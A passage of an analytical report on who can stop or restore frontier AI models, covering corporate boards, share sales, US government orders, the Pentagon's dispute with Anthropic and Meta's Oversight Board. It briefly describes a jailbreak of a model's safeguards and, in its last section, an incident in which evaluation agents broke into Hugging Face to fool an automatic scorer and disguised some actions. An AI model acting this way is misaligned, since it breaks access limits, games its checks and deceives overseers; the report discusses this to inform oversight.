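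Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation gives the committee responsibility for safety and security across all of OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in 2026. He can attend meetings of the company's board but cannot vote at them. Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

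In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Delaware's attorney general accepted the reorganisation on terms that go further and let the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee rarely objects or managers fix problems before it has to.

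These powers concern releases, and OpenAI's statements do not expressly give the committee power to withdraw a model that people already use or to make managers restore one they have withdrawn. The full board could do both, since managers work under its direction and it can dismiss the chief executive. But a director who thinks a shutdown was needless has to persuade colleagues to overrule the safety staff, and will take much of the blame if the danger turns out to be real. A director who wants to delay a release does not face that risk. The committee is therefore better placed to prevent managers from failing to stop a dangerous model than to prevent them from stopping a model needlessly.

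Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from day-to-day decisions. Anthropic designed it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and it has no stated power to block a release or restore a model.

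| Body | Stopping a release | Reversing a stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can delay or halt it | No stated power |
| OpenAI's full board | Can order it | Can order it |
| Anthropic's trust | Only by changing directors | Only by changing directors |
| Anthropic's board | Can order it | Can order it |

The trust's influence depends on whether directors expect it to remove them. Before removing anyone, the trustees would have to learn that something was wrong. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) reports that they receive advance notice of certain important board actions. That doesn't help when managers withdraw a model within an hour. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a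 former White House official.

The trust also shares power with Anthropic's seven co-founders. They jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees have their own class of share, which carries votes only on limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads these rules as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is weakest when managers and staff agree, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

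### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The dismissal tested whether directors can enforce a sudden, barely explained decision that staff and investors oppose, although it took no model offline.

Four of the board's six members made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. No investor had a seat on the board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the announcement.

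On 20 November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. The same day, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman.

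Altman's return was settled four days after his removal. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, and only Adam D'Angelo stayed.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign much more believable, because they could have left without giving up their careers. The board might also have achieved little by holding firm, since much the same team could have carried on the same work at Microsoft. A board that halts a dangerous project has this problem whenever a competitor is willing to hire the people working on it.

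Many people saw the outcome as a correction, because the directors had removed a popular chief executive and would not explain why, even to employees. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale supports much of this view. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but the board had not acted over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The review found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him but had moved quickly, without warning the main people affected, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond.

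Others concluded that staff and investors had defeated the board meant to restrain the company. OpenAI had put a nonprofit board in charge so that directors could make decisions that cost investors money, but when the directors made such a decision, it lasted less than a week. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

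Distrust of a chief executive can weaken a board's oversight of safety even without a specific safety dispute. Directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know, so if they can't trust what he tells them, they can't judge whether a model is safe. Two directors appointed after the crisis oversaw the WilmerHale review, and OpenAI published only a summary.

The staff may have been right to oppose this dismissal and still have shown that the board could not have enforced a better-justified one. It is unclear whether they would have backed down if the directors had shown them convincing evidence, because the directors never tried. The directors were holding Altman to account, in Bovens's sense, without giving an account of their own decision. A board that wants an emergency order to stand should probably prepare its explanation beforehand and be ready to show the evidence, in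 confidence, to a few people the staff trust.

### Employees who want to slow down

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to build better ones. The letter had 1,293 signatories, according to Perez. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

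The letter shows that many employees see a need for more control over the speed of development, which makes it harder to argue that AI staff will always side with growth. But signing it required much less of employees than signing the 2023 letter did. They did not threaten to resign, and they hardly risked their careers because senior leaders also signed, so the letter was not a costly signal in Posner and Vermeule's sense.

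The letter also asks for something no single company can provide. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access) but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. An employee could therefore sign the letter and keep working at full speed without contradiction. Perez adds that controlling the pace of development does not settle how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

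### What staff can disclose

California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers from retaliation for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

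These protections have three limits that matter in an emergency. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers the danger by chance may have to rely on more general employment law. They do not protect employees who go to a newspaper. Quarterly reports to directors are far too slow for a decision made within hours, although an employee can go to the attorney general at once.

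SB 53 is also one-sided, because it encourages staff to expose failures to stop a dangerous model but does little for those who could expose a wrongful stop. An employee who sees managers refuse to stop a dangerous model may well qualify for protection, but one who believes managers invented a danger to get rid of an unprofitable model probably would not, because withdrawing a model seldom creates a catastrophic risk.

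Contracts can discourage both kinds of disclosure. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the terms. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic had concealed similar clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after OpenAI was criticised. The post was written by a critic of Anthropic and relies partly on unnamed former employees. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it was removing them.

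In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to accept that staff could go public if no adequate channel existed. An independent organisation would be particularly useful in a disputed shutdown or withdrawal, because it could hear from engineers who think the evidence for it is too weak as well as those who think managers are waiting too long.

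### What share sales change

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, valuing the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027.

The people who could order a stop at Anthropic now hold large stakes in a company whose share price changes by the minute. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each co-founder sold 3,378,378 shares, worth about $280 million, and kept between 237 and 241 million shares. At the offer price, each remaining stake is worth nearly $20 billion, so a 5% fall would cost each founder almost $1 billion on paper. Their personal loss would be much smaller, because they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

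Directors may own shares too. Before the sale, the company disclosed a proposed $3 million share purchase by Liddell, one of the two members of the safety and risk committee. A charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. Hastings would not profit personally from that fund, but Liddell would lose money if a withdrawal hurt the share price. Three million dollars may be a small sum for a former senior executive, but a safety committee would be easier to trust if its members owned no shares.

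Anthropic's financial commitments may matter more than anyone's personal wealth. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts its future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion, much of which will fall due whether or not a model is earning money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google could therefore make a long withdrawal expensive without needing a vote or a board seat.

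Anthropic could hardly claim that a brief emergency shutdown would bankrupt it. Mowshowitz gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, and its funds before its stock market listing as $131 billion. Taking every Anthropic model offline for five days would lose the company around $0.9 billion in revenue, less than 1% of those funds. The larger risk is that customers would leave for good and investors would mark down the shares.

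Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also warned that it may delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reported. Investors still sought nearly seven times as many shares as were available. If Anthropic stops a model, investors who bought after these warnings will find it harder to say that the company misled them, and they don't have the votes to reverse the decision.

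None of these reports shows that the share sale delayed or prevented a stop. Anthropic published its account of flawed training environments on 31 August, eight weeks before it filed its prospectus, which is slight evidence that the sale did not keep the company from disclosing problems. But Anthropic had mostly dealt with those problems already. A danger that appeared in its best-selling model the week before a funding deadline would be a harder test.

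### When insiders want what outsiders want

Shareholders have a strong interest in preventing a disaster that would ruin the company, but they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, stopping its main model would cost it $75 billion, and a disaster would destroy it. Shareholders who think only of this investment gain from stopping the model when the chance of disaster exceeds 5%. If the disaster would do $15 trillion of harm to society, and stopping would cost society the same $75 billion, society gains from stopping when the chance exceeds 0.5%. When the chance is between 0.5% and 5%, these shareholders would rather keep the model running, even though society would gain from stopping it.

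Diversified investors have interests closer to the public's. A pension fund with shares across the economy would lose money on its other companies if an AI system caused a widespread disaster. If one AI developer in its portfolio stopped a system and customers moved to another, the fund would recover some of its loss. Such investors have good reason to favour a cautious stop, but at Anthropic ordinary shareholders together hold only 49.9% of the general votes.

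Employees know more about the company than almost any shareholder, and an accident would affect them like everyone else. They are most useful to outsiders when they have seen the evidence, can report it safely and would keep their jobs if the company acted on it. Their interests can conflict with the public's when a shutdown or withdrawal threatens the company, as OpenAI's staff believed the board's decision to remove Sam Altman did in 2023. Trustees and directors without shares avoid most of this conflict, but they learn of dangers later than employees do and depend on the people they supervise for the facts.

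Directors, employees and investors pay far less attention to a small product. If a developer needlessly withdraws the threshold model's specialist hospital tool, its share price will barely move, its staff can work on something else and its directors may never discuss the decision. The hospitals would need someone else to object on their behalf.

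## Political pressure from governments and legislatures

A hospital that loses a small but essential AI tool can complain to its representative in Congress, who can write to the developer or raise the matter at a hearing. Politicians can speak for people who have no contract with the company and own no shares in it. In the best-known cases of 2026, though, American officials wanted powerful models stopped or delayed, or, at the Pentagon, available without the developer's restrictions.

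### How officials apply pressure

Officials often begin with a private request. In the spring of 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations. Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source close to the company cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). A private request lets a developer change course without admitting a mistake. But the customer may never learn who asked or why, and then would not know whom to challenge.

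A public letter or hearing puts questions to a company on record, so the company must disclose facts or refuse in public. To answer, its managers have to find out what their staff knew. An agency that opens an investigation can usually demand documents as well. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, is investigating AI companies including Anthropic, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Managers take a bigger risk by ignoring a warning if internal messages may be disclosed, though staff may also put fewer warnings in writing.

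As a customer, a government can also refuse to buy from a developer or tell its other suppliers not to. It can threaten legislation too. A bill such as the AI Kill Switch Act can have some effect even if it doesn't pass, because a company that can already stop its models reliably has a good argument that Congress needn't require it to.

Threats can change a developer's decision even when its model is safe. Suppose officials threaten a developer with a penalty of 30 if it leaves a model on, and the developer sees a 20% chance that they will carry it out. The expected penalty is then 6. In the threshold model, the developer of the flagship chatbot loses 10 if it stops the chatbot and would lose 50 from a real danger. The threat lowers the developer's threshold for stopping from 20% to (10 − 6)/50, or 8%, which is closer to the 2% at which society gains from a stop.

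The specialist tool earns so little that stopping it costs its developer only 5. Escaping the threat is worth more than that, so the developer would withdraw the tool even if it knew the tool was safe, and the hospitals would lose it with no gain in safety. To avoid this, officials must threaten only when a model is dangerous enough, which requires good evidence.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

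Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong filters and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times beforehand and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

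Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They said the officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and that he did so the same day. They added that Jassy was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. In Axios' version, Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and at least five other companies called too.

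Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the company's best model off the market. Officials may have taken Jassy's warning more seriously because it came from a major investor.

On Friday morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and failed. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and The Decoder counts the 90 minutes from then. If the 90 minutes began with the phone call, Anthropic let the deadline pass and complied only after the written order, under which it risked criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

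Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. American rules also treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

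The intervention was the government's, and Anthropic decided only how to carry it out. Anthropic might have kept a few American organisations connected if they could vouch for the nationality of their staff, but it could hardly have arranged that in an evening, and a mistake could have led to prosecution. It left its other models running, so most customers had an alternative. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the government's action the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

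### Was the danger real?

Anthropic disputed the evidence the same night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It understood the technique to be asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

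Later tests by Anthropic supported this. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. The researchers had asked the sort of questions a system's defenders would ask.

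The government's supporters answered mostly through unnamed sources. One told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said that other models did not count as national security threats because none surpassed the level of Mythos.

Anthropic has the better case on the narrow question of what the jailbreak exposed. If attackers could get the same help from weaker models, withdrawing Fable to block this technique prevented almost no harm, and the order caused a wrongful stop. But Anthropic chose and ran the comparison tests itself. A bypass that exposes only routine work may also lead to a wider one, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a broad range of dangerous abilities.

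Officials may also have had other reasons. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Fortune (2026) also relayed a report that the government suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though the evidence was unclear and Anthropic said that officials had not raised it. If such suspicions led to the decision, Anthropic spent Friday responding to the wrong concern.

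### The staged return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed out of the negotiations. People familiar with the talks said his absence reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The choice of executive apparently mattered to this safety decision, though it should not have.

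On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the less protected of the two models, to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Officials could approve these recipients individually. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the withdrawal.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This somewhat supports the company's claim that Fable was reasonably safe to begin with.

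*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes Lutnick's letter lifting the controls. According to the letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on procedures for these models and future ones. The department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition is so broad that Anthropic can't know how to avoid triggering it.

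Foreign customers had lost access to the model because of a dispute in which they had no say. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. At the G7 summit in France the following week, Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". The more often Washington uses this power, the more reason foreign customers have to choose suppliers outside its control, including openly published models that nobody can withdraw.

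### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI avoided a formal order. On 26 June it introduced GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request and called the arrangement voluntary. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June had called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before a wider release.

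Officials from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and pointing out that Trump's order barred mandatory licensing.

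Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it was deciding two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's best models offline. After that, the government could get much the same result from OpenAI by asking. Tom's Hardware reports, citing unnamed sources, that Lutnick called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long-term model".

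The delay did far less damage than the withdrawal because nobody yet relied on GPT-5.6. The testing also gave officials better evidence than a hurried report from another company. But OpenAI would have had trouble contesting the decision in court because the government denied having made one, whereas Anthropic had a letter it could use as evidence.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had the opposite worry, that a developer might restrict a model when soldiers needed it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September, the department insisted on using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it gave up every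 restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand for unrestricted access, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions and argued that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also thought today's models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

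On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label usually associated with foreign adversaries. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The government could instead have let its contract with Anthropic lapse. The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws for the two designations, which Anthropic challenged in different courts.

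| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended it | 8 April: left it in force |
| Main ruling | August: struck it down | 25 September: upheld it, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She called the government's evidence "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model.

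The judges in Washington applied a different law and reached a different result. Two of the three held that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. Anthropic acknowledged that it built restrictions into the model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not allow the government to blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

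Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider its ruling. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

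The majority's reasoning could matter well beyond the two disputed uses. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority read "otherwise manipulate" in the statute to mean "arrange, operate, or control". A developer that can filter, update or switch off a model controls it in this sense, whatever its motive. A company that could be blacklisted for keeping that ability for emergencies may give it up for military customers or hesitate to use it.

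The Pentagon's fear is reasonable, because people could die if a developer restricted a model during a military operation over a false alarm. The department can't simply inspect the model for hidden limits. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who called the technology a "fundamental black box" during the arguments in May. A contract could deal with much of this by listing the faults that justify a stop, naming the officer whom the developer must warn first, and requiring the developer to keep an older version available. The blacklisting leaves these points unsettled for the next supplier.

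Procurement gave the government far more leverage over Anthropic than its spending would suggest. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to its share prospectus, yet the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic has reason to give a high figure while it is suing, but a loss much larger than its government sales is plausible, since many big companies work for the Pentagon and might drop a blacklisted supplier to be safe.

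The lawsuit did make the government narrow its claims. In court, the Justice Department conceded that the designation under the first law would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Hegseth and Trump had announced a ban on all business with Anthropic, so a contractor that relied on their announcement would have given up far more than the government later said that designation required.

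### Congress's questions to OpenAI

Legislators have much less power over a developer than the Commerce Department or the Pentagon does, and they usually get involved later. OpenAI exchanged letters with Representatives Casar and Matsui about six weeks after it began stopping the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in. The letters came too late to affect how OpenAI handled that emergency, though they could still influence how it handles another.

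The letters put some useful facts on record, such as the two security alerts that had not stopped the evaluations. But both members belonged to the House minority and could not issue a subpoena by themselves, so OpenAI could leave Casar's question about the models' risk level unanswered. He needed the answer to judge whether the company's own rules had required a pause.

Parliaments in other countries are in an even weaker position. They can question a developer's local representatives, but the logs and the people who decide whether to stop a model are usually in the United States. Their main leverage is the ability to restrict access to their own markets, which a country would be reluctant to do if its hospitals and businesses already depended on the model.

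Inquiries also tend to follow visible accidents, such as a break-in at another company, where legislators can ask about a specific victim and date. Politicians have little to gain from investigating a needless withdrawal, because the feared danger never appeared and the only harm may be inconvenience to some customers.

### Political pressure as accountability

Accountability in Bovens's sense requires both questioning and possible consequences. Casar and Matsui could ask questions and publish their judgement, but could do little else. The Commerce Department could impose severe consequences within a day, but it gave Anthropic few specifics to answer and drew on advice from companies that did business with Anthropic or competed with it.

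The GPT-5.6 talks were closer to what Bovens described, because officials tested the model and engineers answered their questions before the release. The public saw almost none of this, so outsiders had no way to find out whether officials had demanded something unreasonable or overlooked a serious risk.

Officials can also use safety as cover for a political quarrel. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. He had earlier accused it of being "woke". Judge Lin's finding on motive makes it reasonable to suspect that hostility also influenced the June order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against this, because it suggests officials were worried about models' hacking ability regardless of who built them. But OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic had refused one, so nobody knows how the government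 would have treated a refusal from OpenAI.

Officials need to be accountable too, but courts are slow to hold them accountable. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thought the export-control letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because the laws behind it were not written for AI systems that people use over the internet. Commerce lifted the controls after eighteen days. Anthropic has been challenging the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation since March, and in April the appeals court let the designation stand while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing military purchases in wartime. A company that needs its product back this month will usually do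 better by negotiating, even if it thinks it would win in court.

### Government authority or company discretion

The case for giving governments the final say is that most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no influence over its developer, while companies profit from launching quickly. Governments also have intelligence about attackers that a company lacks. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI compares the industry to players who want to referee their own match.

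The main argument for company discretion is that a developer understands its model and filters better than any official does, and can often fix a narrow fault without withdrawing the service. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, argues that restrictions hold back American developers but not criminals, who ignore them. A government that can stop any model with a phone call can also use that power against a company that has criticised it.

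These arguments are partly compatible. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is fair, transparent and based on technical facts. It objected in June because there was no such process. Developers have good reason to keep the power to act first, because they control the servers and minutes can matter. But their knowledge is a poor reason to let them make the final judgement on a risk to everyone else, since an agency with access to the same tests could acquire much of that knowledge.

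Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was one of the OpenAI directors who removed Altman in 2023, wants a technically capable agency to do this. She would have it assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, because checks tied to a release come under pressure to finish quickly. Officials who heard about a jailbreak on a Thursday would then already have had their own test results for the model and could have judged whether the jailbreak justified a shutdown on Friday.

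## Outside reviewers and agreements between developers

Until a government agency can test models as regularly as Toner wants, developers choose whether to let outsiders examine their decisions. A reviewer needs access to the evidence and the staff, enough expertise to understand both, and freedom to publish its findings. It also needs enough independence that it isn't penalized for unwelcome findings. The company must face some consequence for ignoring the reviewer, or it is only supplying information, in Bovens's terms.

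### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, opened an Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions on individual posts. The members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. Meta promised to obey the board's rulings on particular cases unless that would break the law. It must respond to the board's broader recommendations but may reject them.

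On 6 January 2021, while a crowd stormed the US Capitol, Donald Trump praised the people involved in posts on Facebook. Facebook removed two posts and blocked him for 24 hours. The next day it extended the suspension indefinitely, and two weeks later it asked the Oversight Board to review the decision.

The board ruled on 5 May. It agreed that the posts broke Facebook's rules and that the risk of further violence justified a suspension, but it rejected the indefinite length. Facebook's published penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed period or disable it permanently. An indefinite suspension was none of these, and Trump could not know what would end it. The board called the penalty "indeterminate and standardless" and gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate one. It declined to choose one itself because it thought Facebook was trying to avoid its responsibility.

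Facebook replied on 4 June, setting the suspension at two years from 7 January and promising to consult experts at the end on whether the risk to public safety had receded. It also published a scale of penalties for public figures during civil unrest, from one month to two years, and accepted 15 of the board's 19 recommendations in full. The company restored Trump's accounts in February 2023.

The board had also asked Meta to publish a policy for crises that normal procedures could not handle, with a fixed time for reviewing each emergency measure. Meta adopted a Crisis Policy Protocol in August 2022, fifteen months after the ruling. The protocol is supposed to keep crisis measures targeted and temporary. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta set its automatic filters to remove more content. In December the board overturned two of the resulting removals, in its first expedited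 rulings, and noted that Meta had still not returned the filters to their earlier settings.

The board's rule against open-ended penalties would transfer easily to a model withdrawal. The developer would have to give a date or conditions for restoring the model, and a reviewer could object if it gave neither. A reviewer could also report which questions the developer left unanswered, as the board did when Facebook refused to answer seven of its 46 questions and answered two only in part. The board asked Facebook whether politicians or their staff had contacted it about the suspension, and a reviewer should ask an AI developer the same about a withdrawal. Trump could submit a statement to the board, and customers who lose a model could submit one through a representative.

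Other parts of the arrangement would not apply well to AI shutdowns. Trump's posts were public, but the evidence against a model may consist of secret test results that few lawyers could interpret. The ruling came 104 days after Facebook referred the case, which is a long time to go without an AI service. The expedited rulings of 2023 took twelve days, but they concerned two short videos.

Letting a reviewer order a restoration is also riskier with a model than with a social media account. If the board had wrongly restored Trump's account, Facebook could have suspended it again after the next bad post, but a wrongly restored model could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed. For severe dangers, a developer would be wiser to promise a public response to the reviewer's opinion within a fixed number of days than to promise to follow it.

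### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigators of OpenAI's July 2026 incident had much more technical expertise than the Oversight Board, but a narrower remit. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), answered seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed.

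The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by accident. The attackers broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into passing them. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained actions that an agent had disguised as something else, though only in small experiments. A reviewer who judges a stop from an agent's logs therefore has to ask whether the agent altered them.

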